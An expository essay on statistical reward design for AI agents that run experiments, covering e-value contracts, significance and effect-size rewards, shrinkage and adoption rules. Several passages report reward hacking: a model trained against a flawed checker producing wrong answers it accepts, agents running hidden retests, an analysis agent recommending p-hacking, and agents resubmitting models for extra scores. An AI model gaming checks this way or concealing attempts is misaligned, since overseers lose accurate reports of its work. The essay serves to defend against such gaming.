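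A pass/fail reward no longer steers a model toward correct answers once the model finds wrong answers that the checker accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a flawed checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards when the score measures the goal, and warns that a model can otherwise raise the score without getting better. For an agent that edits training code, the loss on unseen text is close to the goal. That favours the effect reward, provided the agent can't alter the evaluation and the algorithm doesn't magnify differences caused only by the random seed.

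## Can a reward be set so that worthless experiments never pay?

An agent that tests a worthless change earns a significance reward 5% of the time. If it is rewarded for estimated effect size instead, with a floor at zero, it earns 0.4 standard errors on average. These amounts are small, but they add up if experiments carry no penalty. Subtracting a penalty for each experiment removes the gain if the penalty is large enough relative to the reward.

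*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) works out when a worthless experiment is profitable. Its example is a drug company that knows whether its drug works, facing a regulator that doesn't. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug gets back $5 million on average, so it does better not to run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gets back $50 million on average, a profit of $40 million. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are useless.

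The test has the same error rates in both cases, so the regulator can't judge from those rates alone whether the test is strict enough. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls ordinary testing not incentive compatible, because it does nothing to discourage a company that knows its drug is a placebo.

### The condition on the payment

Bates and colleagues call their solution a statistical contract. The payer, here the evaluator, first publishes one or more payment rules. The agent can decline. If it accepts, it picks a rule f, pays a cost C, and runs the experiment, which produces data Z. It then receives f(Z), which is never negative, so its profit is f(Z) − C.

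The evaluator wants this profit to be zero or less on average whenever the change has no real effect. Writing E₀ for an average in that case, and dividing by C, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_0[f(Z)] \le C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\frac{f(Z)}{C}\right] \le 1.$$

An *e-value* is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. The payment divided by C must therefore be an e-value. Conversely, if the evaluator pays C × E, where E is any e-value, the agent's profit is C(E − 1), which averages zero or less for a worthless change.

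An e-value also measures evidence. If there is no effect, it can reach 20 no more than 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push its average above the limit of 1.

The condition doesn't depend on how many of the agent's ideas are worthless, which the evaluator seldom knows. Bates and colleagues prove that when the evaluator knows nothing about the mix of good and worthless ideas, contracts that meet the condition are the only ones that never leave the evaluator worse off on average than offering nothing.

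### The largest safe payment

A bonus r for passing a test at level α costs rα on average when there is no effect, so the condition is

$$r \le \frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

If an experiment costs C, the largest safe bonus is 20C with a 5% cutoff and 100C with a 1% cutoff. In the worked example, if C is the price of the 16 training runs, the bonus at the 5% cutoff could be worth up to 320 runs. Harmful changes pass less often than worthless ones, so they lose money on average.

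The same formula gives the most a drug could earn before placebo trials become profitable. Bates and colleagues put the cost of final trials at $50 million and considered three simplified versions of the American approval rules. The limit is $80 billion if two trials must both succeed, $10 billion for one trial with a stricter cutoff, and about $1 billion if success in either of two trials is enough. The most profitable drugs have sold over $100 billion, though the calculation leaves out lawsuits, reluctant insurers and damage to a company's reputation.

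An effect reward with a floor is k times the estimated effect, or zero if the estimate is negative. For a worthless change, this reward averages about 0.4ks, so k can be at most 2.5C/s if the average is not to exceed C. With 8 seeds per arm, the maximum k is about 3,600C per nat, and an estimate of 0.0014 nats then gives a reward of 5C.

Here is what each rule pays on average at its limit, in multiples of C.

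| Payment rule, 8 seeds per arm | No effect | True effect 0.0007 | True effect 0.0014 | True effect 0.0028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20C if the p-value is below 5% | 1 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| 100C if the p-value is below 1% | 1 | 9.2 | 37 | 95 |
| Estimate with a floor at zero, 3,600C per nat | 1 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

To keep worthless experiments from paying, only the "no effect" column matters, and any of the three rules will do. They differ in how well they pay for real improvements. The floored effect reward pays least because it spends much of its allowance on weak results, since half of all worthless changes get something. (An effect reward without a floor averages zero for a worthless change, so it needs no charge at all. But it exposes the agent to unlimited losses, whereas under the contract the agent can't lose more than C.)

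These limits hold for one fixed design. Bates and colleagues point out that a company trying to bluff would prefer cheap, small trials, and an agent has the same incentive. Suppose the agent switches to one seed per arm, which costs C/8, while the payments stay the same. A worthless change still earns C on average under the significance rule, eight times its cost, and 2.8C under the floored effect rule, about 23 times its cost.

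The evaluator can easily repair the significance reward by setting the bonus at 20 times whatever the agent paid, so that the size of the experiment no longer matters. This isn't enough for the floored effect reward. If the rate per nat falls only in proportion to the charge, a worthless change tested with one seed per arm still returns 2.8 times its cost, because its estimate is noisier. The rate also has to fall as the standard error rises, so the evaluator ends up paying for d/s, the estimate in standard errors, instead of d.

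### What the agent would choose

An evaluator could let the agent choose any payment rule that meets the condition. Bates and colleagues show that if payments are capped at R, a risk-neutral agent, meaning one that maximises its average profit, chooses a rule that pays R when the data favour its claimed effect strongly enough over no effect, and nothing otherwise. The cutoff is set so that the false-positive rate is C/R. If R is 20C, the rule is a 5% significance test. Free choice therefore leads such an agent to the significance reward, and an evaluator who wants graded payments has to exclude all-or-nothing rules from the options.

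Graded payments can also tempt an agent to gamble. A standard e-value is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the data are under a claimed effect m and under no effect:

$$E_m = \exp\left(\frac{md}{s^2} - \frac{m^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

*Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that when the true effect is δ and the agent claims m, the average payment is proportional to exp(mδ/s²), so it keeps rising with the claim. In the worked example, an agent with a true effect of 0.0014 nats earns about 55C on average by claiming 0.0014, and about 3,000C by claiming 0.0028. But the exaggerated claim lowers the median payment from 7.4C to C, because nearly all of the average comes from rare, very large payments.

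The reward also depends on the noise estimate. If the standard error in the formula is 10% too small, a worthless change with a claim of 0.0014 earns 1.8C on average, and a 5% test with the same error pays 1.4C. The evaluator should therefore make its own measurement of the noise, or use one of the contracts that Ramdas constructs, which stay safe whatever the noise is and pay most on average for an honest claim. Those contracts assume that the agent commits to its claim before a verifiable experiment. Ramdas does not address data manipulation, considering it arguably impossible to handle.

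A risk-averse agent will still decline worthless experiments, but it may decline good ones too. One remedy is to cover part of its costs. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), a subsidy combined with step-by-step testing raised the estimated social benefit of antibiotic development by up to 60% over single trials without a subsidy. But if the evaluator refunds half the cost whatever the result, C in the formula halves, and so does the largest safe bonus.

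### Stopping at any time

The formula for the significance bonus fails if the agent can keep adding seeds and stop when it likes, instead of fixing the number in advance as assumed so far. A worthless change tested after every new pair of runs will eventually pass an ordinary 5% test, so with unlimited runs the largest safe bonus is C, which is only a refund.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to this case by replacing the e-value with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when the agent stops. If the agent receives a single payment at the end, the contract ensures that no stopping rule makes a worthless change profitable if and only if the payment divided by C is an e-process.

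In the worked example, the evidence could start at 1 and grow or shrink after each pair of runs, one with the change and one without. If x is the improvement in that pair and v = 2σ² is its variance, the evidence is multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{mx}{v} - \frac{m^2}{2v}\right).$$

If there is no real effect, this factor averages 1 regardless of earlier results. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no rule for when to quit makes a profit on average. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to decide on software releases.

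Evidence can fall again after a good start, which is awkward if the evaluator wants to pay along the way and can't take money back. Chugg and colleagues solve this with milestone payments. The agent receives r the first time the evidence reaches a level a. By a result called Ville's inequality, the evidence for a worthless change has at most a 1/a chance of ever getting there, so the payment costs at most r/a on average. Any list of milestones is safe if

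$$\sum_j \frac{r_j}{a_j} \le C.$$

Suppose C = 1, and the evaluator pays 5 when the evidence reaches 10 and another 50 when it reaches 100. Since 5/10 + 50/100 = 1, the contract is exactly at the limit. At most one worthless change in ten earns the 5 and at most one in a hundred earns the 50, however long the agent continues. A change with a true effect of 0.0014 nats, tested with m = 0.0014, reaches 10 after about 11 pairs of runs on average and 100 after about 20, earning 55 in total.

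A guaranteed payment counts as a milestone at evidence 1 and uses up its full value. If the evaluator promised to return half the entry cost, only 0.5 would be left for the other milestones, so the evaluator would have to halve the two payments above.

In this contract the agent pays once, on entry, and then has no reason to stop, because milestone payments can only add up. If the evaluator supplies the computing, a worthless idea could therefore occupy processors indefinitely. Chugg and colleagues let the payer announce its own stopping rule, which would prevent this.

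In another version by Bates and colleagues, the agent pays for every stage. Each payment is added to the agent's balance, and the total is then multiplied by that stage's e-value. If the agent pays 1 and the first e-value is 3, its balance is 3. If it pays another 1 and the next e-value is 0.5, its balance is (3 + 1) × 0.5 = 2, the same amount it has paid in. This version is a more natural fit for charging for computing, but the maximum number of stages has to be fixed at the start.

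### Charging an AI agent

Unlike a drug company, an AI agent usually doesn't spend its own money on experiments, because it runs on somebody else's processors. C must therefore be a penalty that the evaluator subtracts from the reward. Tian and Yang's penalty for running time is an example, although they didn't set their rewards by the condition above.

If every attempt carries a charge, the evaluator doesn't need to guess how often the agent will try. Suppose the agent retests a worthless change with fresh seeds until it passes at the 5% level. It needs 20 attempts on average, so its average total charge is 20C, which equals the bonus. If it gives up earlier, its average charge and average bonus both fall but remain equal.

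Hidden attempts break this balance. An agent that is charged for one test but secretly runs ten collects the bonus for a worthless change 40% of the time, so its average bonus is 8C against a charge of C. Agents in Anthropic's study of alignment failures gained by resubmitting the same model because they were not charged for another score.

A stricter cutoff is a poor substitute for the charge. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* that if journals correct for a given number of hidden attempts, researchers can respond by making more. They calculate the cutoff that gives 5% false positives even after researchers have adapted. For a one-sided test, it is 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.645, which corresponds to a significance level of about 1% instead of 5%. But this cutoff depends on how often human researchers run out of time, money or patience.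 An agent that finishes an experiment in minutes could make far more attempts before a deadline, so the cutoff would have to be even stricter.

Some attempts, such as reanalysing existing data, use almost no computing. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse tests of website changes. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable results. If C were only the price of processor time, the safe bonus for such a reanalysis would be close to zero. The evaluator therefore has to fix the analysis in advance or charge for each new one as if it were a new experiment.

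Few systems keep the necessary records. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, a typical pipeline doesn't record the comparisons that an agent made and discarded. *OmniScientist* (2026) is an exception, and corrects its tests for every test the agent attempted while debugging. *EurekAgent* (2026) gives agents a budget of time, computing and money. A budget limits the number of attempts, but an agent can still gain from a worthless one if it gets nothing for leaving money unspent.

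Another way to limit the gain from repeated attempts is to make them share one error budget. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divide this budget among all the comparisons a self-improving system might make on a fixed test set, and tell the system only which change, if any, they accepted. With eight candidates per round and a total budget of 5%, each candidate in the first round faces a cutoff of about 0.16%. By round 100, after five acceptances, the cutoff is below one in 10²⁰. Yet the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect is only about 2.6 times as large as at the start, because it grows with the square root of a logarithm. In 200-round experiments on a classification task, this method made no false acceptances, compared with as many as 20.7% of the total under other methods, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points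 of the best alternative.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) also deducts every test from an error budget, but later tests use less of the budget after each accepted update. The share of accepted updates that were actually worse fell from 45.59% under a keep-if-better rule to 2.78%, and the final gain was the highest of the methods compared. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same test questions inflates the scores of new updates. Both systems decide which changes to keep, and the agent loses no reward when a proposal fails. They show that strict accounting need not slow progress, but not that a penalty would stop an agent from proposing worthless changes.

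Whether a penalty for running experiments discourages worthless ones depends partly on the learning algorithm. Under GRPO, a penalty applied equally to every attempt in a group has no effect on the updates. It can discourage worthless experiments only if some attempts in the group reduce or avoid it, by running a less heavily penalized experiment or none.

Even then, the largest safe bonus deters only an agent that is certain its idea is worthless. If an idea has a 1% chance of a true effect of 0.0014 nats, testing it for a bonus of 20C brings a small average profit, even though 89% of such ideas that pass would be worthless. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that real companies are seldom certain either, and that a payer may need to be stricter. Halving the bonus to 10C makes a test unprofitable unless the idea has at least an 8.5% chance of being real. Among ideas with exactly that chance,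 about half of those that pass are real.

The condition also allows worthless ideas to receive a large share of the money. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, note that refunding every agent's costs satisfies it, because nobody makes a profit. If worthless ideas account for 90% of the costs, they then receive 90% of the payments. Their contracts for several agents can also limit that share. They also find that when agents compete for a fixed budget, entering may not be worthwhile even for an agent with strong evidence, because a rival whose evidence grows faster can take nearly the whole budget. Capping the evidence that counts towards the payment protects the other agents.

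Bugs also lower the largest safe bonus. Suppose one experiment in 200 has a bug that makes any change pass. A worthless change then passes a 5% test about 5.5% of the time, and the largest safe bonus falls from 20C to 18C. At the 1% level, it falls from 100C to 67C. At this bug rate, no bonus above 200C is safe, however strict the test, so an evaluator has to make bugs very rare before offering large bonuses for strong evidence.

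### Strong evidence for a trivial effect

An e-value measures how sure we can be that a change helps at all. For any real effect, it tends to grow exponentially with the number of runs. If the agent sets m correctly, a change with a true effect of 0.0002 nats reaches an e-value of 100 after about 900 pairs of runs, and the agent then earns the same 55 as for a breakthrough. Charging 1 for every 16 runs would make this change unprofitable, because the 1,800 runs would cost about 112, twice the reward. But a lower charge or larger milestone payments could make it profitable again.

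A more direct solution is to count trivial improvements as worthless. The condition works for any definition of "no real effect", so the evaluator can define it to include true effects of up to 0.0007 nats. With 8 seeds per arm, an estimate then has to exceed 0.00185 nats to pass at the 5% level. A true effect of 0.0002 nats passes less than 1% of the time, and adding seeds now makes it less likely to pass. However, a true effect of 0.0014 nats passes only 26% of the time, and bringing that back to 64% takes 32 seeds per arm.

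*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accepts a change only if a cautious estimate of its benefit exceeds a minimum, which the designers must choose based on the application's needs before seeing any results. Sun and colleagues include such a minimum in their definition of a false acceptance, although they set it to zero in their main analysis.

Gao and colleagues set their margin on the other side of zero, so their test accepts updates that may be slightly harmful. That makes sense for deciding which updates to keep, because it lets more good ones through. It would be a mistake as a rule for assigning rewards, because a change that does nothing, such as renaming variables, would count as a success and could earn an agent a net reward.

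## How do rules that combine size and certainty compare?

Testing against a minimum worthwhile effect makes a reward depend on both the size of a gain and the evidence for it. Several other rules do this too, and they can rank the same experiments very differently.

As before, d is the estimate, s is its standard error, and c is 1.645, the 5% cutoff. Some rules also need the evaluator to supply a minimum worthwhile effect m, a penalty k for adopting a change, or a *prior*, which is an assumption, made before testing, about how true effects vary. In the examples below, m is 0.0007 nats, k is 0.0003 nats, and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation τ of 0.0007 nats.

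| Rule | Reward | What earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Gated estimate | d if d/s > c, otherwise 0 | A larger estimate, once it is significant |
| Minimum-effect test | 1 if (d − m)/s > c, otherwise 0 | Good evidence that the gain is worth having |
| Lower confidence bound | d − cs | A gain that is large even on a pessimistic reading |
| Shrunken estimate | wd | A larger true effect, on the evaluator's best guess |
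| Adoption value | wd − k, or 0 if that is negative | A larger expected profit from using the change |
| Smooth significance | 1/(1 + exp(c − d/s)) | Stronger evidence, whatever the size of the gain |

The weight w in the shrunken estimate is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

With 8 seeds per arm, s equals τ and the rule halves the estimate. With one seed per arm, it divides the estimate by nine. If the prior is right, wd is the average true effect among experiments that produce the estimate d.

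### Five experiments

Suppose an evaluator scores five experiments. The first tests a trivial gain with 800 seeds per arm. The second tests a bold idea with one seed per arm and gets a large estimate. The other three use the usual 8 seeds per arm and test a solid moderate gain, a real improvement that just misses significance, and a worthless change that looks good by chance. Figures are in units of 0.0001 nats, except for the three rules marked with an asterisk, whose rewards run from 0 to 1.

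| | Precise trivial gain | Noisy large gain | Solid moderate gain | Near miss | Lucky null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2 | 42 | 21 | 11 | 13 |
| Standard error | 0.7 | 19.8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Significance reward* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect reward | 2 | 42 | 21 | 11 | 13 |
| Gated estimate | 2 | 42 | 21 | 0 | 13 |
| Minimum-effect test* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
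| Shrunken estimate | 2.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Adoption value | 0 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Smooth significance* | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The solid moderate gain ranks first or ties for first under every rule except the effect reward and the gated estimate, which both give the noisy large gain twice as much reward as the solid one. Shrinkage gives the noisy large gain less than half the reward of the solid one and ranks it below the lucky null. The trivial gain ranks last under the effect reward but a close second under smooth significance.

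No rule ranks the near miss above the lucky null. Both experiments have the same standard error, but the lucky null has the larger estimate, so any rule that rewards larger estimates will rank this worthless change higher. Telling the two apart would require more seeds.

The scores of single experiments don't show how an agent could exploit a rule, so the table below gives the average reward for a worthless change under four of the rules, in the same units as before. The last column compares two ways to use 16 training runs: testing eight worthless ideas with one seed per arm, or testing one worthless idea with eight seeds per arm.

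| Rule | 8 seeds per arm | 1 seed per arm | Gain from splitting the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated estimate | 0.72 | 2.04 | 23 times |
| Minimum-effect test* | 0.004 | 0.023 | 45 times |
| Adoption value | 0.38 | 0.09 | 1.8 times |
| Smooth significance* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 8 times |

The shrunken estimate averages zero for a worthless change, as long as the evaluator also counts negative results. The lower confidence bound averages −11.5 for such a change with 8 seeds per arm and −32.6 with one, so it penalizes an agent for testing worthless ideas, and the penalty is larger when the agent uses fewer seeds.

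### Paying the estimate only when it is significant

Technology companies commonly use the gated estimate to reward the teams that test new features, according to Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), in *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*. Their analysis, from Meta, gives the average reward for a true effect δ as

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{gate}}] = \delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}-c\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(c-\frac{\delta}{s}\right).$$

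The first term is the true value the company gains by launching whatever passes. The second is the reward due to luck. A worthless change earns only the second term, which is then about 0.1 standard errors. That is a quarter of what the same change earns from an effect reward with a floor at zero, but it still grows with the noise.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that no fixed cutoff solves this problem. In a worst case, one idea is excellent and many others are worthless but have extremely noisy measurements. However strict the cutoff, if those measurements are noisy enough, the experimenter earns more by giving each worthless idea a tiny test than by testing the excellent one, and the company gains nothing. Edits to one training program usually have similar seed noise, but an agent might come to favour edits that make training less stable.

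The gate also keeps the sudden jump in reward at the cutoff. With 8 seeds per arm, an estimated effect of 0.0011 nats earns no reward, while one of 0.0012 nats earns 0.0012. With one seed per arm, the jump is 0.0033, nearly three times as large.

One fix is to use separate data for the significance test and the reward. The evaluator applies the test to one set of runs and, if the change passes, sets the reward to the effect estimated from a fresh set. Luck in the first set then doesn't affect the size of the reward, and the average reward is exactly δ times the probability of passing. In the worked example, the evaluator could test with 8 seeds per arm and base the reward on two fresh seeds per arm. A worthless change would receive zero on average, and one with a true effect of 0.0014 nats would receive about 0.0009. The reward has to be negative when the fresh estimate is negative, because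 otherwise lucky estimates would raise the average reward without unlucky ones offsetting them.

Holding back a fifth of the data loses at most a fifth of the achievable value, provided the cutoff is no higher than two standard errors. The loss was smaller in simulations by Soumalias and colleagues with 1,600 ideas, most of them slightly harmful. When the experimenters knew how good their ideas were, splitting the data lost 1.0% of the best achievable value, while the ordinary gated estimate lost 7.4%. When they knew this only roughly, the losses were 11.6% and 42.1%.

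The other repair uses all the data for both jobs and subtracts a penalty of sφ(c) for every test, whether it passes or fails. The penalty equals what a worthless change would otherwise earn by luck on average, which is 0.00007 nats with 8 seeds per arm and 0.0002 with one. Worthless changes then earn zero on average, and harmful ones earn less than zero. But the rule still distorts the choice among good ideas, and Soumalias and colleagues can guarantee only about 18% of the achievable value.

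An evaluator can also add the two basic rewards instead of multiplying them. In the model in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an engineer receives a fixed bonus when a feature passes its test, plus a share of the feature's eventual value. If the engineer shares fully in losses as well as gains, the value share alone aligns the engineer's interests with the company's. The bonus can become necessary when the engineer's losses are capped, because the engineer then loses too little from harmful features that pass by luck.

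In one important case, where a feature usually has no effect, the best contract of this kind is the bonus alone. This argument for the significance reward depends on the company wanting to keep most of the profit, since a value share pays the engineer a lot for a big success. An evaluator loses no money by giving an AI agent a high reward, and can also make the reward negative. For an agent, the model therefore mostly supports rewarding the true effect, as far as the evaluator can measure it with fresh seeds.

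### A minimum worth having

Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in 2026, combined a minimum effect with a significance test. Entrants had ten minutes on eight processors to train the best language model that would fit, with its code, into 16 megabytes. According to Runpod, which supplied the computing, a new record had to beat the previous best by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show significance at p < 0.01. Three runs were typically enough.

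The margin matters more here than the test does. Suppose the seed noise is the same as in the worked example, the old record's score is exact, and the test is against the full 0.005 nats. An entrant with three runs then needs an average improvement of about 0.0069 nats. With unlimited runs, the required improvement falls to 0.005 nats, so extra seeds can lower it by less than 0.002 nats.

If every speedrun record earns the same reward, an entrant can collect more by dividing one improvement into several records. The margin also limits how finely they can divide it, but small gains then earn nothing on their own. Entrants can combine them instead, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises an entry that merged two or three earlier improvements with several new ones.

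Under the minimum-effect test, the reward still jumps at a threshold, now an estimate of 0.00185 nats with 8 seeds per arm, and larger estimates get no extra reward. The test also passed the noisy large gain, which had only one seed per arm. A worthless change never has more than a 5% chance of passing, but its chance gets closer to that limit as the test gets noisier, so splitting the runs multiplies its reward by 45. Requiring a minimum number of seeds would help.

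### Subtracting the uncertainty

A reward equal to the lower confidence bound has no sudden jumps. Each extra 0.0001 nats in the estimate adds 0.0001 to the reward, and reducing the standard error also increases it. For a single test with a fixed plan, the bound exceeds the true effect only 5% of the time, so an agent is rarely over-rewarded.

This caution is expensive when an idea is bold and the test is cheap. A change with a true effect of 0.0028 nats earns an average of −0.0005 with one seed per arm. A change worth a tenth as much earns 0.0002 if the agent tests it with 800. An agent under this rule has good reason to avoid quick screening, although screening is how djdumpling and classmates found out which of their speedrun ideas deserved eight runs. The bound is better suited to a final confirmation than to the early stages of a search. (If the evaluator replaces negative bounds with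 zero, cheap tests no longer lose reward, but worthless ideas start to earn a little from noise.)

The ranking also depends on the level chosen, and no level is obviously right. At the 5% level, the noisy large gain and the solid moderate gain are practically tied. At the 10% level, the reward is 0.0017 nats for the noisy gain and 0.0012 for the solid one, while at the 1% level it is −0.0004 for the noisy gain and 0.0005 for the solid one.

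### Shrinking the estimate

Shrinkage also penalises noise, but in proportion to how misleading the noise is likely to be. If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the winner's curse. Suppose an agent draws 20 ideas from the prior, tests each with 8 seeds per arm and submits the one with the largest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 0.0019 nats and the idea's true effect is about 0.0009. Halving the estimate gives the right answer, and the evaluator doesn't need to know that the agent tested 20 ideas.

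Amazon has tried something close to this with human teams. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, studied a part of the company's customer-facing site where many product teams test new features. Until 2024, the teams' scores were close to the raw estimates. In 2024, the group in charge of that part of the site began using shrunken estimates to score the teams and to decide what to launch.

Kessler's model predicts that raw scoring leads teams to run many imprecise tests of unambitious ideas, and that shrinkage pushes them towards fewer, more precise tests of bolder ones. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and the typical standard error fell by more than 30%. The spread of true effects roughly doubled on one measure and rose by about 60% on another. Launches fell by more than half, yet the estimated value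 of the testing programme rose by about 60%.

This is the best available evidence on how a combined rule affects the choice of experiments, because it comes from a real change of rule. It isn't conclusive, because the launch criteria changed at the same time and the spread of true effects is hard to estimate from such noisy tests. A different part of Amazon's site kept raw scoring and saw no similar improvement, which makes a company-wide trend a less likely explanation. Kessler's model also suggests a risk for automated research. As the cost of a test falls towards zero, raw scoring leads a team to run as many tests as possible, with hardly any precision or ambition.

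The weak point of shrinkage is the prior. Before 2024, Amazon's central experimentation team offered shrunken estimates that were almost identical to the raw ones, because it had assumed an implausibly large spread of true effects. The same mistake in the worked example would be setting τ to 0.007 instead of 0.0007, which would raise the reward for the noisy large gain from 0.0005 to 0.0039 nats.

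An evaluator can estimate τ from past results by subtracting the variance due to seed noise from the variance of the estimates. But an agent's ideas change as it learns. If it moves on to bolder ideas whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.0028, the right weight with 8 seeds per arm is 0.94, and an evaluator who still uses 0.5 rewards those ideas at only about half of what they are worth. If the agent runs out of ideas and tests renamed variables, the old prior gives their estimates too much weight. Negative results would cancel the excess reward, but if the evaluator replaces them with zero, the average reward for each renamed variable is 0.00014 nats.

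The agent could even influence the prior on purpose. Suppose the evaluator calculates τ from the agent's last 100 experiments, and one of them is a terrible edit that raises the loss by 0.02 nats. That edit triples the estimated τ and raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Kessler's model avoids this problem by assuming that whoever sets the scores can see how ambitious the team's ideas are. An evaluator would do better to estimate the prior from experiments that the agent can't choose, or to limit the influence of extreme results.

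A bell-curve prior also shrinks breakthroughs too much. With one seed per arm and the noise of the worked example, it would shrink the 0.115-nat gain from Si and colleagues' search to 0.013 nats, even though that gain is 58 standard errors above zero and can't be seed noise. A prior with fatter tails would barely shrink such a result while still shrinking ordinary ones, but it would also barely shrink an equally large gain produced by a bug.

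### A smooth reward in particle physics

Replacing the cliff with a gradual slope gives a learning algorithm something to work with when every attempt fails. Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, did this in a system called ALBERT. A small language model, which they trained from scratch on a formal notation for physics, proposes theories of which particles exist. A program then calculates what each theory predicts and compares this with a measurement. The misfit σ is a statistical significance, but here a low value is good, because it means the theory agrees with the data. The reward is

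$$R = \frac{10}{1+e^{\sigma-1}}.$$

The reward is 7.3 for a misfit of 0, 5 for a misfit of 1, and 1.2 for a misfit of 3, so a badly wrong theory still gets a higher reward than a hopelessly wrong one. The factor of 10 has no real effect because Alexander and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards.

The researchers gave ALBERT the particles that physicists had confirmed before 1990, when the top quark was still missing. After 320 proposals it had found six theories that fit, all of which included a particle with the top quark's properties. It is unclear how much the smooth reward contributed to this success, because the data consisted of a single number, the mass of the W boson, which many theories could match by adjusting their free parameters. Alexander and colleagues explain that separate rules of mathematical consistency were mainly responsible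 for ruling theories out.

ALBERT also couldn't exploit noise the way an experimenter can, because its measurement came from a finished experiment and it couldn't collect more data or try for a luckier result. An agent that runs its own experiments can do both, and a smooth curve makes trying for a luckier result more attractive. With the curve in the table of rules, a worthless change earns 0.20 on average, four times as much as under the sharp 5% test. The largest bonus that keeps worthless experiments unprofitable therefore falls from 20 times the cost of the experiment to 5 times. A steeper curve would reduce this problem but would also bring back the sudden jump in reward.

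### What adoption gains and costs

An evaluator usually runs experiments to decide whether to adopt a change. The right rule then depends on how much a good decision helps and how much a bad one hurts, and the usual 5% cutoff reflects neither.

The economist Charles Manski has made this case about medicine for years. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he criticizes trials for conventionally allowing a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment but a 10 to 20% chance of missing a good one, with no reason for treating patients' losses so differently. He also objects that a test ignores how large those losses are.

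Manski and Tetenov instead judge a decision rule by its *regret*, the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the difference between the two treatments' outcomes. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes their comparison for a trial with 145 patients per treatment. If doctors choose the treatment with the better average, the largest possible regret is 0.01, or one percentage point in the chance of a good outcome. If they keep the old treatment unless the new one is significantly better, it is 0.05. Regret under this second rule is largest when the new treatment is better by 8 percentage points, in which case doctors keep the old one about 60% of the time.

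The same comparison in the worked example gives almost the same ratio. With 8 seeds per arm, adopting any change with a positive estimate has a maximum regret of 0.00012 nats, against 0.00059 for the 5% test. Even with one seed per arm, adopting any positive estimate has a maximum regret of 0.00034, which is lower than the 5% test's with 8. So an evaluator who cares equally about both kinds of error, and has only two versions to choose between, should not use a significance threshold.

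Companies that test many ideas reach a similar conclusion by another route, since their past tests show what to expect from new ones. With a prior that has mean μ, and a cost k for adopting a change, adoption is worthwhile if

$$d > k + (k-\mu)\,\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}.$$

If the average idea does nothing and adoption is free, this reduces to d > 0, which means a p-value below 50%. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) calculated a best cutoff of 45% from tests at eBay. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) also found that the best cutoff for a Netflix programme was closer to 50% than to 5%. In one of its simulations, the 5% rule lost nearly 80% of the possible gains.

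They also calculated that a 5% cutoff would be right for that programme if adopting a change cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the company minded losses about 60 times as much as it valued gains. A pessimistic prior can also justify 5%. In the worked example with 8 seeds per arm and no cost, it is the right cutoff if only about 5% of ideas help at all. That prior may be too pessimistic for Netflix, but it isn't unreasonable for an agent, since Karpathy's agent succeeded even less often.

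When adoption carries a penalty, no single p-value cutoff suits every test. The cutoffs below are the best ones for the original prior and a penalty of 0.0003 nats.

| Seeds per arm | Smallest estimate worth adopting (nats) | Matching p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 9% |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.0004 | 14% |
| 128 | 0.0003 | 3% |

With one seed, the estimated gain has to be large because most of it is probably luck. With 128 seeds, gains too small to be worth adopting would easily be significant, so the p-value threshold has to be strict to exclude them. The adoption-value reward handles both cases automatically because it is positive only when adoption is worthwhile.

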